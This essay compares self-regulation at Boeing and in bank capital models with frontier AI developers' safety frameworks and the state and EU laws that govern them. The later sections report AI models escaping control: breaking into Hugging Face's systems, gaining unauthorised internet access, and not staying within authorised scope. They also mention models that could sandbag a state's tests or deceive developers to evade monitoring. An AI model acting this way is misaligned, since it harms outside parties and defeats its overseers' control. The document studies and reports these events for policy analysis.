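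Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases a faulty sensor activated the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

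Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. The first version worked only in unusual high-speed turns and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle of the wing to the air. It could now move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and do so again if that sensor still gave a high reading. According to a 2019 *New York Times* investigation, FAA engineers had looked at the early version, but the agency then handed approval of the system to Boeing and never independently assessed the more dangerous later version.

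The FAA kept the decision about how much training pilots would need, but it relied on Boeing for the facts. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training, which would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. Its chief technical pilot asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed without knowing how much the system had changed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot the following year.

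### What the congressional investigation found

The House committee investigated for 18 months. Its final report blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The nearly 250-page report came from the committee's Democratic majority (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*), but Congress passed the reform law that followed with support from both parties.

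According to internal records the committee obtained, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The usual assumption in certification was that pilots would react within four seconds. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, because presenting it as new might mean more certification work and training. An employee who acted for the FAA agreed.

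In 2015 another designated employee, an engineer whose job included protecting the public, asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. This was the right question, but colleagues reassured the engineer and the design stayed as it was. The problem was therefore not a lack of knowledge inside the company. Braithwaite's reporting duty might have helped, but only if somebody had treated such a concern as a formal objection and management had overruled it.

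Pressure also affected people who might have spoken up. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the designated employees who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists among the main findings that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts. Moving the work back to the agency would not have helped in those cases.

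Boeing and FAA officials maintained that the MAX had complied with the certification rules. If they were right, the problem was the rules as well as dishonest paperwork, because the rules allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could lead to a crash if pilots responded slowly. In AI terms, this is the difference between compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and adequacy assurance, which judges whether that framework is good enough.

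### What Congress changed and what the FAA gave back

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. When a maker of large airliners selects employees to act for the FAA, the agency must now approve each one and assign them advisers from its own staff. Managers who interfere with these employees' work face civil penalties. The agency may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. The Act also gave manufacturers' employees whistleblower protection.

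An expert panel that the Act required reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that left fewer opportunities to interfere with designated employees. But managers could still retaliate through pay or layoffs, and a law that forbids pressure cannot easily stop employees from keeping that in mind.

Each finished aircraft also needs a certificate that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of manufacturing defects.

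The FAA's control over final certification did not prevent the next failure, because the agency did not know what had happened on the factory floor. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate a few months earlier, but its inspector had no practical way to see the missing bolts behind the cabin wall.

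In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a designated employee to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Two weeks later the agency announced that it would return to Boeing part of the power to issue certificates. From 29 September, Boeing and the FAA would issue them in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The agency said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely.

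The missing bolts support the FAA's reasoning, although the timing looks strange. An inspector probably learns more by watching workers install a panel than by signing a form when the aircraft is complete. Alternating weeks also let the agency compare the faults that each side finds, provided the aircraft are similar. A state could return a power to an AI developer in the same gradual way and continue to make some of the decisions itself.

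### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators require a minimum because a bank failure can hurt the whole economy. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, agreed the first such minimum, which was 8 per cent of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. The weights were crude. A loan to almost any ordinary company counted in full, so a €1 million loan needed €80,000 of capital whether the borrower was solid or close to bankruptcy.

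That gave banks a reason to prefer riskier companies, which paid more interest for the same capital. In 2004 the committee's second agreement, Basel II, let banks with approved models estimate the risk themselves. In the simpler version, the bank estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year, and in the advanced version it also estimates how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted. The committee's formula then calculates the capital needed to survive a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse.

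A bank might lend €1 million to a large company for two and a half years and expect to lose 45 per cent of the money if the company defaults. With a 1 per cent chance of default, the formula gives a risk weight of about 92 per cent, and the bank needs €74,000 of capital. With a 2 per cent chance, the risk weight is about 115 per cent, and the bank needs €92,000. A bank that reports 1 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent can therefore hold €18,000 less capital than it should, a shortfall of about a fifth.

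Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it, and the bank also had to use the model's estimates in its own lending decisions. The second condition should have made false estimates hurt the bank's own business. But a bank could follow the model when calculating capital and still charge more to a borrower it knew to be riskier.

### The German test of banks' estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, 2022) tested the estimates with loan-level data from Germany, which introduced the new rules in 2007. Banks moved their loans to the model-based system in stages, so for some years the same bank had loans under both systems. This let the study compare loans whose estimated risk affected the bank's capital with those where it did not.

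In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates for loans under the model-based system exceeded the estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. This is a large error when a typical estimate is only 1 or 2 per cent. The data cover the financial crisis, when even an honest bank would have underestimated defaults. But the crisis affected loans under both systems, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

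Banks charged more interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests that their loan officers knew the risk was higher than the figures sent to the supervisor. Underreporting was also greater at banks that had more to gain from it. The published paper concludes that banks adjusted their reporting to lower their capital requirements, and that large banks, which could afford the models, gained at the expense of smaller ones. A bank can do this without falsifying any records, by choosing among several defensible methods and submitting the one that gives the lowest number. A supervisor who examines only that method may find nothing wrong with it.

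Supervisors could check banks' risk models and correct them. In 2013 the Basel Committee published an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points either way from a benchmark of 10 per cent. From 2016 to 2021 the European Central Bank carried out 200 on-site investigations of models at 65 banks, which raised the risk-weighted assets covered by those models by about 12 per cent, or €275 billion. This review took five years and began almost a decade after the banks had started using the models.

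### The 72.5 per cent floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own models. The bank must calculate its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with standard weights set by regulators. It then uses the model total or 72.5 per cent of the standard total, whichever is higher.

Suppose a bank's assets come to €100 billion under the standard weights and €60 billion under its models. At 8 per cent, the bank would need €4.8 billion of capital under its models alone. The floor raises the total to €72.5 billion and the requirement to €5.8 billion. The bank still benefits from its models, but gains nothing by lowering its estimate below €72.5 billion.

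The European Union's floor started at 50 per cent on 1 January 2025. It is 55 per cent in 2026 and should reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with concessions for some loans until the end of 2032. The floor would not affect the bank in the example in 2026, because 55 per cent of €100 billion is less than the bank's own figure of €60 billion. It would first affect the bank in 2028, when the floor rises to 65 per cent. Britain postponed its version to January 2027. Canada stopped at 67.5 per cent and in February 2025 put off further increases indefinitely. The United States had been stricter since 2011, when its regulators barred large banks from using models to go below the ordinary requirement.

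Banks object that a floor brings back the old problem. If a lender's mortgages are very safe, the standard weights exaggerate their risk, and the lender has a reason to sell them and buy something riskier with the same weight. The floor does have this drawback, because it limits the damage from bad models by ignoring some of the information in good ones. Regulators accepted the drawback because they could not reliably tell good models from bad ones.

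### Whether the regulator could redo the work

In aviation and banking, the firm knew more than the state and could gain from an optimistic answer, and the people who did the checking depended on the firm for their pay. The FAA had a procedure for appointing Boeing's unit, and supervisors had approved the German banks' models, but neither step guaranteed that later judgments would be honest or cautious.

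The cases differ in how easily a regulator could redo the firm's work, and banks were the easiest to check. Borrowers default every year, so a supervisor can compare thousands of a bank's predictions with actual defaults. It can also ask several banks to assess the same loans, or apply its own standard risk weights. None of these methods is precise, but together they revealed a consistent error in the banks' favour and gave regulators a figure on which to base a limit.

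The FAA could redo Boeing's work too, at much greater expense. Before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020, more than 40 of its staff spent over 60,000 hours reviewing the changes and testing the aircraft. It had the legal power to examine MCAS as thoroughly in 2016, but nobody had told it that this system, among thousands of parts, needed such a review. It also had no second calculation, like a bank's standard weights, to show that Boeing's answer was too favourable. The reform law's disclosure duties address this weakness more directly than returning sign-off to the agency does.

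How easily a regulator can check a chemical plant's self-assessment depends on the danger. The regulator can compare the releases a plant reports with the chemicals it buys, or measure some of the releases. An accident plan is harder to check because most plants go years without a disaster, whether their plan is good or bad.

AI safety decisions vary in the same way. An agency with enough access can repeat a developer's test of whether a model can break into a network. Judging whether the safeguards around that model will hold for the next two years is closer to judging an accident plan, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check the developer's estimate against. A state could still adapt the output floor by running a simple capability test of its own and requiring a minimum set of safeguards for any model that passes, whatever the developer's assessment concludes. This would sometimes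 require safeguards for harmless models. Developers might also train their models to do badly on the test, so the state would have to keep it secret and change it often.

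## AI developers' own rules and how they have kept them, 2023 to 2026

Boeing and the German banks checked their own work under arrangements that a regulator had approved and could withdraw. The leading AI developers had more freedom between 2023 and 2026. They wrote their own safety frameworks, judged whether they had followed them and changed them when they saw fit, although some laws began to require developers to publish them. For most of this period it was hard to tell how much the frameworks restrained developers, because none had reported a model at the levels where the strictest rules applied. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that one of its models might have reached those levels.

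### Promises made in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to a list of voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* has eight items, including promises to test major new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what each model could and could not do. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. None of the eight items dealt with when a company should hold a model back, so a developer could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

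Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined how well sixteen companies had kept these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring sheet and marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had disclosed nothing about it. The study therefore shows that outsiders had no way to check how well the weights were protected, but not that they were badly protected.

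At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework. Each company would set its own level at which a risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

### Who decides inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards around them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate and whether development and release may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

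The board and the trust must approve a report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. A second opinion is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure would find that argument tempting. However, the policy does not specify who judges whether a case relies heavily on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

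Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review but does not oblige the company to act on the findings of either. The company must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and redactions prevent readers from judging the risk for themselves. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, which is compliance assurance. The external review comes closer to adequacy assurance.

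OpenAI's main advisers are the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group reads the test results, judges whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" threshold, and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the decision, and can do so without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. At both companies the chief executive, who is responsible for the business, holds or shares the power to approve, so neither company fully has the separation that Fama and Jensen described.

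Google DeepMind's 2025 frameworks gave less detail about individual roles. When a model approached a capability threshold, the response plan went to "appropriate" governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

Each company also decides how bad an outcome must be before its framework applies. OpenAI sets its threshold at harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Legislators set a much lower one, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

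### Changing the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but need not give the public advance notice. OpenAI's chief executive decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework after the advisory group makes a recommendation, also with no notice period. OpenAI must publish material changes to its legal compliance document, with its reasons, within 30 days after the update. Neither company has to invite public comment before changing its rules, whereas most new FINRA rules go through public comment first.

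Anthropic has been fairly open about its lapses. In its policy log, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some tests without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it also did not design its tests to establish a promised safety margin, equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power. The company judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible. But it was the only judge, and it addressed the late tests and the missing margin by relaxing its rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin.

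A change in May 2025 drew more criticism. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on theft, from the threats its next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic reasoned that the standard dealt with dangers that arise when many people can use an unguarded model, and that users were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than an employee was to steal the model. That may be right, but the timing made it hard to tell whether the company had changed its mind about the danger or had run out of time to meet the standard.

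Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that its newest model had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Under the July 2026 version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing the research. For example, if a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a doubled year would need about 81-fold.

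In July Anthropic added that a steady or slowing overall pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It argued that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration. This is a reasonable technical point, but crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for a compulsory external review. Anthropic can therefore postpone that review by rewording the threshold.

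OpenAI loosened its rules too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" and dropped this limit in April 2025. Since then the test has been whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient, as it had decided what counted as medium risk. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised its clearer categories and its attention to models that evade safeguards.

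### When a rival is less careful

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and removed its best-known promise, not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to doing the latter on its own.

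Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this has not happened yet. It still promises to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the danger, but has not matched them itself.

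The commitments do not cover the case in which a careless rival is close behind, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still be free to pause then and would "strongly consider" it. The earlier policy also made an exception for reckless rivals, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic publicly acknowledged the overall risk. The old policy required the company to justify going ahead, whereas the current one requires it to stop only if it finds that special conditions apply.

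OpenAI's clause is narrower. It lets the company adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, find that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition prevents OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the worst of any developer's, but they could still end up only slightly better than the worst. Google DeepMind also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

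Each of these clauses makes sense for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless developer could weaken the protections at three others. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge is therefore also a good argument for a rule that binds every developer, and Anthropic says as much. It thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether that case was adequate.

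### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company did not realise that its own models were responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. By then Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack. OpenAI then announced that the models involved included one it had not released, and promised to take its completed review to the advisory group and the board committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes the company's later admission that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

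A second problem arose within weeks, on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A Critical model can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

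The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at this level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller projects under stricter controls. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not resume their work until it met the new requirements. The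 Next Web reported that the new monitoring, now compulsory for the most capable training runs, increased the computing power they needed by about 20 per cent.

On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

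Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on how one reads it. The company wrote new requirements, tested its safeguards against them and restarted the large run only once they were in place, which arguably satisfies the instruction to specify safeguards first. But some development continued throughout, and the company alone judged whether its new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. On 1 September it was still applying the thresholds in the 2025 text. It also did not name the person or body that made the decisions, so outsiders cannot tell what the advisory group recommended or whether the board committee objected.

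In mid-August OpenAI also broke up its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor. Spreading the work may have put safety staff closer to the engineers. Still, the head of that team was one of the people who could propose changes to the company's legal compliance document, and a company can reorganise its internal checks, which it could not do with a regulator.

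On 20 September an OpenAI model in training gained limited access to the internet, which it was not supposed to have. The company again stopped work, halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It later built a control that can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, and the advisory group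 "may" review these judgments.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, and the evaluations dated back to April. On 31 August, the company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

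These pauses are the best evidence so far that developers can restrain themselves. The developers lost time and computing power, and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up a planned launch in a competitive market. OpenAI also acted quickly, changing its training rules within weeks, whereas the European Central Bank took five years to review the banks' models.

But most of the stops followed an accident or a near miss. In each case the company chose what to stop and, if work resumed, when to restart it. The public record probably also makes the companies look more cautious than they were, because a developer has more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that management refused one its staff had asked for.

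### Whether a company may judge public risk

Some critics would object to this arrangement even if every pause had been well judged. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI, from American courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. It rated each on the same six questions as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The voluntary commitments failed on four, the worst result of any approach. They failed on legitimacy because developers define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, and on accountability because no outside body can demand a justification or impose a penalty. They also failed on what political theorists call non-domination, because the people affected cannot challenge a decision, and on resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's internal safeguards break down.

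Rost made all the ratings himself and presents the patterns as hypotheses. He acknowledges that the commitments may score badly because they are voluntary, regardless of how capable the models are. The ratings for public bodies complicate his case. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, failed on the power to correct or halt a system because it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot block a release. The developers were only "strained" on that measure. The European Union's AI Act was rated "strained" on legitimacy, even though it has the strongest democratic backing of the six. Giving a decision to a public body therefore solves little unless that body has real powers and can explain how it uses them.

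The main opposing argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out that nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents, whereas AI could cause many kinds of harm through systems that do not exist yet. He argued that mature risk management could take decades, so developers should publish rough commitments early, try them and revise them often, as they do with products. He thought critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company soon after writing this, so he had an interest in the conclusion, though that does not affect whether his argument is sound.

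The record is mixed by Karnofsky's test. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year, and gave a reason for most changes. OpenAI had published two and needed the third before finishing it. The events of 2026 support his view that developers learn quickly from practice. Before July OpenAI relied too much on isolating its models, and by November it was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring them in most settings. A regulator writing rules in 2024 might well have missed the problem with relying on isolation.

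The comparison with products is weaker because AI developers' mistakes can harm outsiders. A customer who dislikes an early version of an app can stop using it, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment, and the lesson came from an attack on it. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports letting developers draft and revise the detailed rules, because they learn fastest what works, but not letting them decide how much risk is acceptable.

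## Laws that let developers write the rules and let the state check them, 2023 to 2026

Three American states and the European Union have turned developers' safety frameworks into legal duties. Under these laws a developer still writes most of its own safety rules, but authorities can punish it for breaking them, and the EU can also overrule some of its decisions. China goes further by requiring a government review of certain public AI services before they open.

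The American laws are milder than the bills that came before them. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has no such ban. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, but dropped it from the final text, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

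### Which models and dangers the laws cover

The state laws apply to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

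These definitions specify which harms a developer has to consider, but unlike aviation's numerical limits, they don't specify how likely a harm can be before the developer has to stop.

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates many kinds of AI, and its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), drafted by independent experts, explains in detail how to meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

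### Who holds each decision

The table compares the four laws on the eight safety decisions. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's rules on frameworks and audits start a year later.

| Decision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acceptable risk | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer sets and justifies its criteria; Commission may challenge the result |
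| 2. Thresholds and safeguards | Developer, in a published framework | Developer, in a published framework | Developer, in a published framework | Developer, for risks that include four named in the Code |
| 3. Testing | Developer; must describe its use of outside testers | As in California | As in California | Developer, usually with outside testers; Commission may evaluate the model itself |
| 4. Whether safeguards suffice | Developer | Developer | Developer; a yearly auditor checks compliance with the Act | Developer; Commission may demand more |
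| 5. Training and internal use | Developer; sends the state summaries of the risks of internal use | As in California | As in California | Developer; the Act excludes most work done before a model reaches the market |
| 6. Release | Developer; must publish a report by the time of release | Developer; also needs a current disclosure statement | As in New York | Developer; Commission may restrict or withdraw the model |
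| 7. Reporting | State requires incident reports within 15 days | State requires them within 72 hours and may add duties | State requires them within 72 hours | EU requires them; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 8. Halting, recall and punishment | Fines up to $1 million; no power to halt or recall | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to halt or recall | As in New York | Commission may order a recall, and fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

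The three states have therefore kept the power to punish and set the rules on reporting, but left the first six decisions to the developer, most of them with a duty to disclose. The EU can also veto several of these decisions.

### How a developer becomes bound by its own framework

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside testers, security for unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. If a developer fails to follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. This is close to Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but he proposed that an agency approve the rules first, and no official in the three states has that job.

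If the state doesn't have to approve a developer's framework, the law is only as strict as what the developer wrote. Suppose one developer promises to give two outside organisations six weeks to test every new model, while another promises "appropriate external input where useful". The first breaks the law if it gives its testers five weeks, while the second probably complies even if it uses no outside testers at all. Both frameworks look complete because both describe an approach, but the developer that promised more has taken on more legal risk, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise less next time.

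Under SB 53, the developer can also change its rules without anyone's consent. It only has to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When Anthropic dropped its pledge on adequate safeguards in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, it met this requirement by publishing the new policy with its reasons.

It isn't always clear which of a company's safety documents legally bind it. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for legal compliance. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so a court might hold OpenAI to both. If only the compliance document counted, a company could put its strongest commitments in the other one without being legally bound by them.

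The law bars a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, though the developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Staff who work on safety incidents can report a serious danger to the Attorney General, and the developer may not retaliate. Publication also lets rivals, customers and journalists compare frameworks. These provisions would probably expose a company that lied about its tests, but they don't let the state act against a company that honestly publishes a poor standard and meets it.

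Legislators had reasons for stopping there, since a threshold written into a statute in 2025 might have been out of date before the next session, and California had no agency with the staff to judge one. SB 53 does require a state department to recommend changes each year to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but it has no similar process for reviewing whether developers' frameworks are good enough.

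### What the states will learn

California and New York both require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by announcing it in writing, but in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The two states require more than Europe does in this area. The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a model that a company uses only internally may largely fall outside it.

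The duty to report accidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control of a model, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack that OpenAI's models made on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in this way. Regulators may therefore receive no official reports of the near misses they could learn most from.

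The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, with large developers sharing its costs. The office can make rules to carry out the Act and consider further reporting duties, such as providing information after an incident. This could considerably increase what developers report without a new statute. The Act doesn't clearly let the office set thresholds or reject a developer's framework.

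A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it every two years. The statement only identifies the company, its owners, its offices and its contacts. It expires like a licence, and like the permission that gave Parliament its hold over the East India Company, but the Act names no safety ground for refusing one. The fine for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue.

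### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require an outside check. Large companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The state passed the law although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

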